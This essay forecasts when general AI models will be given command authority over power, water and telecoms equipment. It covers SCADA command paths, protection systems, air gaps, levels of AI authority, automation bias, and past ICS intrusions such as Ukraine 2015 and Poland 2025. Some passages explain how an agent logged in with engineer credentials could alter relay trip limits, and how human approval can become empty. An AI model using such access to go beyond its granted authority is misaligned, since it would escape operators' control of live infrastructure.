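# Forecasting when general AI models will be granted control over critical infrastructure

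## Control systems, air gaps and general AI models

Critical infrastructure means the systems a modern society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and communications. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts sixteen sectors, and *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) reports that all sixteen use computers to control physical equipment. Nearly all of those computers run narrow programs, each written or trained for one job. A general AI model, such as a large language model, is trained for many tasks and can take on new ones from a written instruction. The forecast is about when, and by what route, infrastructure owners will give such models operational authority, meaning permission to issue commands that change the state of live equipment. Making it requires some knowledge of how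 commands reach equipment, what can stop them, and what engineers have meant by keeping control systems apart from other computers.

### One command, from screen to breaker

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor or operate physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator (such as a valve, motor or switch) acts to reduce the difference. When the equipment is spread over a wide area, operators monitor and control it through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software.

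Opening a circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects a power line, is one of the simplest SCADA commands, but it can require several steps beforehand. Under *Substation Switching Procedures*, from the Washington State utility SnoPUD, an employee who wants a station taken out of service submits a request. The system operator verifies it, prepares a switching order, and works with the employee to move the load elsewhere before opening the breakers remotely.

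*Supervisory Control* (Ahmad, 2026) describes how such a command travels through a modern plant. The operator clicks on the breaker, and the software checks that this user has authority over it, that nobody has blocked it for maintenance, and that no other console is working it at the same time. Once the operator confirms the command in a window, the SCADA server sends it over a network to a local controller. This is either a remote terminal unit (RTU) or a programmable logic controller (PLC), both small industrial computers wired to the equipment. In older installations, the controller switches on an output channel, which activates an auxiliary relay that drives the breaker. In newer ones, the controller passes the command to a digital relay that operates the breaker through its own contact. The breaker opens, and its position is sent back as a two-digit code: 01 for on, 10 for off, and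 00 or 11 if something is wrong.

The local controller can also block a command. *Substation Circuit Breaker SCADA Cut-Over* (Stokes, 2018) describes rewiring a breaker that needs pressurized gas to interrupt the current. If the pressure falls, a contact in the gauge closes and the dispatcher sees an alarm. If it keeps falling, a second contact closes. The RTU then locks the breaker out, so the dispatcher's commands have no effect, and uses neighboring devices to isolate it from the grid, because a breaker short of gas may fail to interrupt the current.

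### What protection systems can overrule

These checks are backed by the protection system, independent equipment that forces a process into a safe state whatever the operator or the control system commands. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US energy regulator, lists its parts on a power line: instruments that measure current and voltage, relays that detect faults, breakers that the relays trip, batteries, and communication channels. When a branch touches a line, the relay trips the breaker. The breaker often recloses after a preset delay, in case the fault was temporary. If the fault is still there, the breaker disconnects the section until a crew arrives. Backup relays are installed in case the fault persists. All this happens far faster than supervisory control. Trip signals have to arrive within milliseconds, and modern substation networks keep them separate from the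 slower SCADA traffic, as EEPower's *Substation Components* explains.

Suppose an operator, or a program with an operator's permissions, closes a breaker onto a power line that still has a tree lying across it. The command passes every check in the control room and the breaker closes, but a protective relay reopens it before anyone has read the screen.

Protection covers less than this example might suggest. Relays react to dangerous electrical conditions, and opening a working breaker that feeds a hospital may not create one. Grid operators prepare for such losses by running the system so that it can lose its most important generator or line without overloading the rest. After a loss, FERC notes, they must generally restore that margin within 30 minutes. The grid can therefore usually survive one wrongly opened breaker, but it may not survive a dozen within ten minutes, and software can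 easily issue that many commands.

Safety systems are also not always fully independent of control systems. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants use a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators that shuts a process down when it crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers historically built these systems with no connection to the rest of the control system. Stouffer and colleagues report that some modern ones communicate with it, and some vendors sell control and safety as a single device. The digital relay in Ahmad's newer scheme is similar because it carries the operator's command and may also run interlock checks on it. Its independence depends partly on who may change its settings.

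### OT, IT and the air gap

OT is managed differently from office information technology (IT). An office worker can restart a frozen computer, but the owner of a continuous industrial process often cannot restart the control system without disturbing production, and so plans outages days or weeks ahead. IT staff give priority to the confidentiality and integrity of data, while OT staff put human safety first and the process second. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that IT components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15 years or longer, so a controller that a utility installs in 2026 may well still be in use in 2040. These long lifetimes slow any change that needs new field equipment, but they may slow the adoption of AI less than one would expect. An AI agent (software in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through other programs) could send commands through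 the existing SCADA software without replacing the old controller.

Early OT was isolated and used its own protocols and specialized hardware. Cheap Ethernet, internet protocols and standard operating systems have been replacing these, as companies sought to connect plants with head offices and give staff remote access. The earlier isolation is called an air gap, which CISA's glossary (2020) defines as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical one, so a person has to carry any data across. *Common ICS Cybersecurity Myth #1*, from the industry alliance ISAGCA, calls the air gap a myth and points out that even an air-gapped plant needs software patches and configuration files from outside, which may arrive on a USB drive.

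Industrial computing is usually described with the Purdue Model, which sorts systems into levels from field devices (0) up to corporate networks (5). A committee of the International Purdue Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems developed the underlying reference model for computer-integrated manufacturing, and the Instrument Society of America published it in 1989, according to *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM*. *Why a CIM Reference Model* presents integration as the best way to meet the goals of any production plant, but security engineers later adopted the scheme as a guide to keeping systems apart. *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures*, from the security training institute SANS, acknowledges that the model was not intended for cybersecurity. The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where OT meets IT. Where no connection crossed it,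 people called it the air gap. As businesses asked for more plant data, administrators put firewalls there, along with buffer networks where traffic from either side has to stop.

Whether the model still describes real plants is disputed. In a 2019 conference debate that SANS recounts, Brad Hegrat argued that the convergence of IT and OT had made it obsolete. Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was probably obsolete but defended the layering as a way to see how information flows. Langill's weaker claim is enough for forecasting, because the levels give a common vocabulary for where a piece of software sits. Government agencies have already used them to describe where AI sits.

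### Where AI sits on the map

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA published that December with eight partner agencies at home and abroad, contains a table of AI uses by Purdue level. In condensed form:

| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
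| 1 | Local controllers (PLCs, RTUs) | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | Predictive models that give early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

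According to the agencies, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, and language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This is the best short official statement of the starting position, but it has limits. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, and the agencies did not count installations. They also do not specify what kind of model may advise the operator at level 3. A Purdue level describes where software runs, not what it is permitted to do, so an agent on the business network could open a breaker if the firewall let its commands through and the SCADA server accepted its account.

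### Three kinds of automation

News that "AI runs the grid" could refer to any of three kinds of system. Fixed automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance. It includes protective relays, most safety systems and ladder logic, a common way of programming controllers. A learned controller gets its behavior from data, but its makers built it for a single process with known inputs and outputs. A general AI model acting as an agent follows instructions in ordinary language and decides which steps to take and in what order, without being limited to one process or a fixed set of inputs and outputs. It may also respond differently when given the same input twice because, as CISA notes, developers usually build some randomness into language models.

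When a transformer overheats on a hot afternoon, a relay disconnects it at a set temperature. A learned controller might predict the overheating an hour ahead and shift some load. An agent could read the alarm, look up the maintenance record and the weather forecast, and write a switching order of the kind SnoPUD requires. If it had the authority, it could also carry out the order through the same on-screen windows a human operator uses.

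Fixed automation is more than a century old. Summerhayes (1913), in *Automatic substations*, described a substation in Detroit that supplied a lighting system and was controlled entirely from a distant station, while automatic devices started, loaded, stopped and protected the machine. Allen and Taylor (1915), in *Automatically Controlled Substations*, observed that the circuit changes an attendant watched for could operate relays directly. They considered the attendant unnecessary for guarding against overload and runaway, because reliable devices already did so. Lisberger (1928), an engineer at Pacific Gas & Electric, described fifteen years of extremely rapid development in *Abridgment of the automatic substation and its relation to the electric distribution*. These engineers were describing progress in their own field, so their accounts may be somewhat enthusiastic.

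Present-day grids automate much more. FERC explains that if a large generator in Kentucky fails, generators from Miami to Toronto automatically raise their output. Speed regulators on the turbines, called governors, respond within a fraction of a second, before any operator can act. If the grid's frequency falls too low, relays cut off whole groups of customers without prior approval to keep power on for the rest.

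Grids have been partly automatic for more than a century, so the question concerns a new kind of decision-maker. Utilities automated the tasks where an instrument could measure the relevant condition and an engineer could specify the response in advance. People kept the rest, such as deciding which line to take out of service today and whether an odd reading means a broken sensor or a broken pump. An agent would take over this remaining work. Stouffer and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that preset algorithms often suffice for simple control, while systems as complex as air traffic control require humans to make sure that each action serves the larger purpose.

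### The inference from past assurances

A separation assurance is a public or engineering commitment to keep a safety-critical system apart from general-purpose computers or networks. The hypothesis to test is that if earlier separation assurances failed under cost pressure, current assurances about AI may fail too, such as the assurance that it will only advise and a person will approve every command.

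Recurring costs plausibly push owners to connect isolated control systems. Remote connections reduce labor costs and response times, and plant data feed billing and optimization, so keeping a system isolated costs its owner money every year. SANS lists these savings among the reasons companies connected their systems. Limiting an AI to advice has a similar running cost, because a person must read the advice and act on it.

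The inference also has weaknesses. A network link does not itself grant control, so a company can send pressure readings to head office without giving anyone there the power to close a valve. Broken assurances are also easier to find than kept ones, because breaches are investigated and uneventful decades leave no record. Cost may also be the wrong explanation. Allen and Taylor's case for dispensing with the attendant rested on devices that already worked reliably. If separation ended mainly where the replacement had been shown to work, the history would support a forecast based on the reliability of AI agents more than one based on the savings they offer.

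Forecasters use such history by choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone collects 20 separation assurances and finds that 14 failed within 25 years. The base rate is 70% over 25 years. If the risk was the same every year, that is 1 − 0.3^(1/25), or about 4.7% a year, and about 38% over ten years. Now suppose that only 8 of the 20 concerned the power to issue commands, and that 2 of those 8 failed. The base rate falls to 25%, and the ten-year figure to about 11%. The second class resembles the AI case more closely, but it is so small that one more failure would raise its ten-year figure to 17%. A forecaster can report both figures, explain which class deserves more weight, and then adjust for the ways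 AI agents differ from the earlier cases.

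## Deciding what counts as control

A forecast needs a question that someone can settle on a given date. "Will AI control the power grid by 2035?" doesn't meet that requirement because "control" is ambiguous. If a language model drafted a switching order and a dispatcher approved it, two careful people who watched this happen could disagree about whether the AI controlled the grid.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how forecasters usually repair such questions. It separates questions fit for public tournaments from those that are too hard to resolve, and a few words can move a question from one group to the other. For example, the list treats the number of AI labs that will have let a certain outside evaluator examine a model before release as too hard to resolve, but the number that "will publicly be known" to have done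 so as fit for a tournament. The same change in wording helps with infrastructure questions, because outsiders can seldom inspect a utility's permission settings. For terms that are hard to define, the list proposes a "resolution council", a panel that rules on the answer. Forecasters then have to predict the panel's ruling as well as the events themselves, so it is better to define as much as possible in advance.

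### Six levels of authority

The scale below describes what a model may do to live equipment. The examples come from an imaginary water utility.

| Level | What the model may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyzes exported data | Studies last month's pump records on an office computer |
| 2 | Advises an operator live | Reads the current tank levels and suggests starting pump 3 |
| 3 | Prepares an action a person must approve | Fills in the start command, which waits for the operator's click |
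| 4 | Acts within fixed limits while a person can veto or reverse | Starts the pump after a 60-second countdown that the operator can stop |
| 5 | Acts without review of each action, bounded by protection systems | Runs the pumps all night, with pressure and motor trips as the backstop |
| 6 | Can change those limits | Raises the permitted tank level or resets a trip |

The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, because at level 4 the model's action goes ahead unless the operator objects. Up to level 3, the equipment stays as it was if the operator does nothing.

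Levels 4 and 5 differ in whether anyone can intervene. A veto requires a person who is watching, has time to think and has a stop button that works. Some actions also have physical effects that a person can't reverse by canceling the command. A dispatcher can reclose a breaker, but canceling the command that flooded a street won't drain it. If a utility grants a model level 4 control and then leaves the control room empty at night, the model has level 5 control until morning, even if the written procedure specifies level 4.

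An agent could reach level 6 without anyone deciding that it should. If it were logged in with an engineer's password, it could change the trip settings of the same digital relay that carries its commands.

Each level describes how much control an agent has over a particular task. The same agent might schedule pumps at level 5 and advise on chlorine doses at level 2, so a claim that a utility "is at level 5" is unclear unless it names the task.

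### How published scales compare

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide work into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argue that designers can automate each to a different degree. Their ten-step scale, a standard reference in research on people and machines, covers choice and action. At step 4 the computer suggests one option. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at step 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at step 7 the computer acts and then reports. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 above therefore falls between their steps 5 and 6. Their top three steps differ mainly in how much the computer tells the person. None of the ten steps takes into account how large an action the computer may take, so a household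 thermostat, which acts without asking or reporting, would rank near the top.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* gives more weight to consequences in its "notional" levels from 0 to 4. Level 1 covers uses that would not affect a plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At Level 3, the machine decides and operates under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without oversight. A footnote classes a reactor protection system as automation because it acts on predefined rules, whereas an autonomous system's actions and their timing result from training on data. That definition of autonomy excludes relays but would cover a learned controller built for a single pump, so it is not limited to general AI models.

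The telecoms industry rates the autonomy of its networks from 0 to 5. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), a technical specification for mobile networks, assigns five kinds of task to people, to the system or to both. From Level 2 upward, the system executes everything. People make the decisions at Level 2, share them with the system at Level 3 and hand them over at Level 4, where they still help set the goal. At every level, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides a conflicting decision by the system.

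The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), from the telecoms industry association TM Forum, uses the same grid and applies Levels 1 to 4 only to selected scenarios, such as managing faults in one part of a network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* notes that a Level 4 network still has an operations team. TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management keeps manual review for certain repairs, which would be level 3 on the scale above. The rating also doesn't specify what kind of software makes the decisions. ETSI accepts rule-based control as one route to autonomy. TM Forum holds that Level 4 requires AI, but a narrow predictive model could qualify.

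The nearest equivalents are approximate:

| Level here | Parasuraman and colleagues | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | ETSI and TM Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: exported data | Outside the ten steps | Level 1 | No close match |
| 2: live advice | Steps 2 to 4 | Level 1 or 2 | Level 2 |
| 3: person approves | Step 5 | Between Levels 2 and 3 | Level 2 or 3 |
| 4: person can veto | Steps 6 and 7 | Level 3 | Level 3 or 4 |
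| 5: no review of each action | Steps 8 to 10 | Level 3 or 4 | Level 4 |
| 6: can change limits | No match | Level 4, in part | Level 5, in part |

"Level 4" in a headline could therefore refer to a reactor that runs without human oversight or a phone network with a full night shift of human operators. Before using the number, a forecaster has to find out who is authorized to stop the system and which actions they can stop.

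### When approval becomes empty

How well Level 3 works depends on how carefully the operator reviews each proposal before approving it. An operator whose agent has been right for months has little reason to study its next proposal, since doing so takes minutes and nearly always ends in approval. Psychologists call the resulting habit automation bias, which means relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

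*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the experimenters invented the AI and chose its error rate, the results show how people respond to advice they trust but are a poor guide to how often a working control room would fail.

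Other experiments found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and put it at 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The type of participant also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own work. Other studies of that kind did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies of paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

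Grid dispatchers are experts doing their own work, which favors the lower estimates, but the design of the approval screen may favor higher ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Accepting a switching order may take one click, while rejecting it can mean writing another from scratch. Asking the model to explain its suggestions may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce the bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

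A control room's records could show whether its operators really review what they approve, but the override rate is ambiguous. Suppose the imaginary water utility has an agent at level 3 that proposes 1,000 pump actions a month, and operators reject 4. The override rate is 0.4% whether 4 proposals were bad and the operators caught them all, or 20 were bad and they missed at least 16. To learn what share of the errors operators catch, someone has to audit a sample of approved actions or insert deliberately wrong proposals on a simulator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure from an earlier review, which counts the cases where a person first judged correctly and then changed their answer to match wrong output. Using it would require operators to record their own choice before seeing the agent's.

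Time per approval is easier to collect. If a proper check of a pump action takes two minutes, 1,000 checks a month take about 33 hours. If the median approval takes four seconds, the total is probably nearer 67 minutes, and nobody is doing the checks. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds mixed evidence on whether time pressure causes automation bias, but an operator who had no time to read the tank levels did not review the action, whatever the cause.

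### Three questions about one deployment

Suppose this utility serves 300,000 people, its agent is a general AI model, and the arrangement just described is still running at the end of 2030. Three versions of the forecast question are:

- Version A: By the end of 2030, does a general AI model choose actions that a named infrastructure operator carries out on live equipment?
- Version B: By the end of 2030, does a general AI model issue commands to live equipment at a named infrastructure operator without a person approving each one?
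- Version C: By the end of 2030, do at least half of the country's water utilities with more than 100,000 customers meet the test in version B?

Under this deployment, version A resolves as "yes" because the agent chooses which pumps to start, but version B resolves as "no" because an operator approves every command. Version C also resolves as "no" unless many other utilities have gone further, since one utility cannot settle it. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI was running the city's water, but that would not mean that a forecaster who had given version B a probability of 5% had made a mistake.

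Suppose the utility replaces the approval button with a 60-second countdown. The answer to version B becomes "yes" that day, even though operators who used to approve in four seconds may behave as before.

The main question is version B, with the date left open: by a given date, does a general AI model issue commands to live equipment at a named infrastructure operator without a person approving each one? A "yes" requires level 4 or above. The test is formal permission because outsiders may learn that permission was granted but will almost never see approval logs. The question may therefore resolve some time after people have begun approving commands without judging them. Where override rates and approval times become public, a forecaster should record this empty approval separately as an early sign.

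The model must choose the action, so software that turns a dispatcher's spoken "open breaker 12" into a command does not count. A model that sets a target for an ordinary controller does count if the controller acts on it without waiting for a person. A person who approves a schedule listing every pump start has approved each action, but a person who approves only a goal, such as keeping the tanks between 60% and 90% full, has not. Live equipment means equipment in ordinary service, which excludes simulators and staged demonstrations. It must also help deliver the service that makes the operator critical, so the air conditioning at head office does not count. The operator's own statement, a regulator's record or credible reporting must identify the operator, so a vendor's story about an unnamed customer is not enough.

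Under these terms, changing the configuration of a working mobile base station counts as control just as much as sending a command to a dam gate. An AI model may therefore meet the definition in communications well before one does in electricity or water, so forecasters should give a forecast for each sector as well as an overall one.

### The first operator and the typical operator

The main question requires only one operator anywhere in the world to grant level 4, and that operator could be a small one with a single pumping station. Version C concerns the typical operator, and could be met many years later. To use invented numbers, if each of 1,000 operators independently had a 0.5% chance of granting level 4 by some date, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%, while the expected share of operators doing so would be only 0.5%. Real operators are not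 independent, because they share vendors, insurers and regulators, and one bad accident could stop them all. This lowers the 99% figure, but the gap between the two figures can remain wide.

Telecoms companies' ratings of themselves show such a gap. In IBM's survey of telecoms executives, *Navigating autonomous networks*, 6% reported that their network was at Level 4 and 22% expected to be there in three years. By those answers, some operators have already reached Level 4, but the typical operator will still be below it in three years. The telecoms scale they used doesn't require the deciding software to be a general AI model, so the 6% figure can't be used to resolve the main question. The companion question about the typical operator is whether at least half of the operators in a named sector and country will meet the main test by the same date.

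## Checking past assurances in power, water and industry

For decades, engineers, vendors and plant owners described industrial control systems as isolated. Their statements are an obvious reference class for today's assurances about AI, but not everyone used "isolated" in the same sense. Some meant that the systems had no outside link of any kind, while others meant only that nobody outside could operate the equipment.

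The connections discovered later also vary. A data link carries readings out of a plant. A remote-access path lets someone outside log in to a computer in the plant. A command path lets someone outside change what the equipment does, and remote access becomes a command path once the account has permission to issue commands. Evidence about command paths matters most because the main question concerns commands to live equipment.

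### Siemens and the air gap

In June 2011 Siemens published a notice about security flaws in one of its PLCs. It advised customers to protect the automation network with the measures it described, or to isolate it from all other networks "using an air gap". In the same week Stefan Woronka, the company's director of industrial security services, told a Siemens conference to "forget the myth of the air gap" and said that the completely isolated control system was history. Eric Byres, a control engineer, presented the two statements together in *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale* (2011). He later reported in a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Siemens had removed the air-gap advice from all its notices a few months after the conference.

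This reversal has unusually clear dates, but it is a weak example of a broken promise. Siemens offered the air gap as one of two options and did not say that any customer's plant was isolated. It also didn't take a plant failure for Siemens to drop the advice. Woronka's remark suggests that its own specialists had stopped believing in complete isolation before the notice came out, and that the delay of a few months was the time Siemens took to update its written advice.

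Byres also searched the vendors' engineering manuals and found no air gap in Siemens's diagram of a high-security plant or in the security manual of its competitor Rockwell. Rockwell's own notices told customers to block outside traffic with a firewall or similar device. The manuals were a better guide to practice than the notice was. An AI vendor's setup instructions, including any option to skip human approval, may likewise reveal operators' practices sooner than the operators' public statements will.

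### What inspectors had already found

The Siemens notice came after years of contrary evidence from the US government. A presidential commission warned in 1997 that the growing use of SCADA in energy made it easier to do serious damage by computer. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, then described how companies were joining control systems to their business networks, which gave managers live data and let engineers "monitor and control" the process from different points on those networks. Many companies also left dial-up modems open for remote maintenance, sometimes with no check on who was calling.

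Seven years before Siemens recommended an air gap, the engineers had access through a command path that owners had chosen to build. However, GAO relied on documents and interviews and did not estimate how many plants had such access.

The incidents it lists had little in common. In 2000 a rejected job applicant in Australia reportedly used a radio transmitter to get into the controls of a sewage system on as many as 46 occasions, releasing about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not have stopped him. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer reportedly infected a nuclear plant and blocked traffic on the control networks of at least five utilities. The worm spread fast enough to crowd out legitimate commands to equipment, without needing to send any of its own.

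The most quoted figure comes from Sean McGurk, who directed the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations center. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on May 25, 2011 confirms that he gave it in testimony. He said that in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, the department had never found the operations network separated from the business network. The two networks had an average of 11 direct connections, and 250 in the most extreme case.

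Those sites were probably far from a random sample, because a company that believed its controls were isolated had less reason to invite government assessors. McGurk did not explain how the department chose them. If 200 of them had been chosen at random, finding none separated would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of all sites were separated, because (1 − 0.015)^200 is roughly 0.05. As it is, the result is strong evidence about companies that agreed to an assessment but weak evidence about the rest.

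McGurk also did not say how many of the 11 connections could carry a command. A promise that nobody at head office could open a breaker might therefore have held at many of the sites he described, even though a promise that no link existed would have failed at all of them. The difference matters because, as he told the committee, the department showed in a 2007 demonstration called Aurora that someone could use digital protective circuits to destroy large rotating machines. A command path that reaches protection equipment can therefore defeat the usual safeguard.

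### Byres and the definition of a gap

Byres begins his case against the air gap with a point ISAGCA also makes, that a plant needs files from outside. He added that a USB stick or a laptop can carry the same malicious software as a network connection and is harder to monitor. In his 2011 article, he also wrote that when a plant is down and an outside expert could restart it sooner, the expert will get remote access "99% of the time". The number is rhetorical, but an AI agent could plausibly get its first login in the same way.

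Whether a USB stick breaks an air gap depends on the definition. Under CISA's definition, the gap remains when a person carries data across. Byres counts the stick as a connection to the outside world. By his standard, almost every assurance of isolation has failed. A forecaster who adopted it would get a base rate near 100% and learn very little about who could operate the equipment. CISA's definition suits the main question better, since a model at head office cannot run pumps through a file that somebody carries in once a month.

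Some readers of *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth* (Byres 2011, updated 2012) defended the air gap in their replies. The security researcher Paul Ferguson wrote that physical isolation removes most threats, even if not all, and that calling it impossible was "disingenuous". An anonymous reader argued that isolated networks cost so much that organizations keep them for their most sensitive information, where few security people will see them. Neither reader named a plant. Byres was chief technology officer of a security company and had a commercial interest in persuading owners that disconnection was not enough. Even so, he allowed exceptions for trivial devices such as his home thermostat and possibly for the reactor controls in nuclear plants.

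### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, and the program most likely got in on removable media. It changed how the centrifuges ran while operators saw normal readings. An air gap in CISA's sense can therefore be intact and still fail to stop outsiders' instructions from reaching equipment.

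Stuxnet is a less useful precedent for AI than its fame suggests. Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel built it, and an air gap that takes a state's resources to cross is still an obstacle to everyone else. Iran also never decided to let an outsider run its centrifuges, whereas the main question here is when owners will give AI models permission to control their infrastructure.

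The attacks on Ukraine's grid came through network connections. In December 2015, intruders got into the business networks of three regional electricity distributors, took over the remote access that staff used, and opened breakers through the operators' control software. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until crews restored it by hand. A year later, malicious software at a transmission substation near Kyiv issued breaker commands itself, and part of the city lost power for about an hour.

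The usual accounts of these two attacks don't include any promise of isolation, so the attacks can't count as broken assurances, but they do provide evidence about command paths. In 2015, the companies had already built a route from office computers to breakers for their employees to use. At such a company, permission may be the main barrier between an AI agent and level 4 authority.

### Poland, December 2025

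On December 29, 2025, attacks on energy sites across Poland tested several forms of separation. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, while the security firms ESET and Dragos suspected another group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers an attack on at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm had a remote-maintenance device that was exposed to the internet and let some accounts log in without a second proof of identity. Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, but this device also enforced the segmentation, and the attackers had administrator rights on it. They disabled local controllers, and the grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers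 could have interrupted generation, but that losing all of the farms would not have destabilized the national grid.

Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened at another site, a heat and power plant serving about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that one of the plant's controllers communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network. Investigators ruled out that the controller had been visible on the internet. The attackers had entered the private network from a wind farm, and they could reach the plant from there because the network was configured to let any connected device contact any other. They shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reloaded the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heating.

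The grid operator had required its messages to the wind farm's controller to pass over a serial link, a simple connection that carries industrial messages without opening a general network route. The farm complied, but the requirement did not cover management of the mobile router attached to that link. The attackers got through using the router, and the heat plant lost its turbine. A rule requiring a person to approve every breaker command could fail similarly if it left an AI agent free to administer the devices that carry the commands.

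CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It now advises plants to trust a private mobile network they can't inspect no more than they trust the internet.

### Counting controllers on the internet

Scanning companies can check for some connections without asking the owners. They contact public internet addresses and record which ones respond the way industrial equipment does. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 hosts (machines reachable at a public address) running control-system services or related tools in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. Roughly 70% of the hosts were on consumer and mobile networks, often at pump houses, substations and other unstaffed sites.

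The security company Bitsight gets a higher number by counting the unique addresses that responded in each month of 2025. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, found about 170,000 across 13 industrial protocols, or about 180,000 across 15. Addresses on mobile networks change often, so a single device may appear more than once, and some apparent controllers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

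Both series have flattened. The SANS Internet Storm Center had noted a rise of about 30,000 exposed systems over the three years from 2021. Bitsight's monthly count peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year, although Bitsight had expected it to pass 200,000. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted too much exposure.

These totals are weak evidence of how often separation fails. Nobody knows how many controllers exist, so the exposed share cannot be calculated. The true number must be many times larger than the counts, and most controllers are presumably not directly reachable. Many of the exposed devices are also unrelated to critical infrastructure. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) put the US total at about 40,000 devices, of which more than half ran building systems such as heating and only about 18,000 were likely to be industrial.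 A device that responds to a scan will not necessarily accept commands from a stranger. However, the counts miss every plant that an intruder can reach only through its business network, the kind of connection McGurk described.

Attackers can also exploit exposed systems without industrial expertise. More than 80% of the hosts that Censys found also run an ordinary IT service, such as a web login page (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

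In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems at US water and wastewater utilities, most often through a programmable logic controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). CISA reported that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also reports loss of pressure, flooding, and altered control programs at at least one organization. Officials had no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

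According to CPO Magazine's report on CISA's findings, many of the organizations with exposed controllers did not know about the exposure. The FBI saw similar setups, supplied by third parties, at several victims. A utility manager could therefore have said in good faith that the pumps were isolated, unaware that a contractor had installed a modem that nobody added to the network drawings. AI could arrive the same way if a maintenance company starts using an agent on its existing connections. This would not count toward the main question until someone disclosed that the agent had permission to act.

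### Where separation held

A one-way link, also called a data diode, lets readings leave a plant but lets nothing return through the same connection. Byres does not consider it an air gap, because information still crosses. That objection hardly matters to the question of AI control, because managers who receive the readings can monitor the pumps but cannot start them through the link. A general AI model in the same position could analyze the data and advise an operator who read its suggestions on another screen, but it could not send commands through the link.

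Help Net Security's *End the air gapping myth in critical infrastructure security* describes a German steel mill that was attacked after allowing two-way communication with a monitoring interface when one-way communication would have been enough. The column gives few details, so the case is at best an illustration. One of Byres's readers pointed out that one-way links are expensive and do not remove the threat from programs like Stuxnet. It would be very useful to know how many plants have replaced a one-way link with a two-way one. An owner who does this deliberately chooses to let instructions in, which is much closer to granting an AI authority than a cyberattack is.

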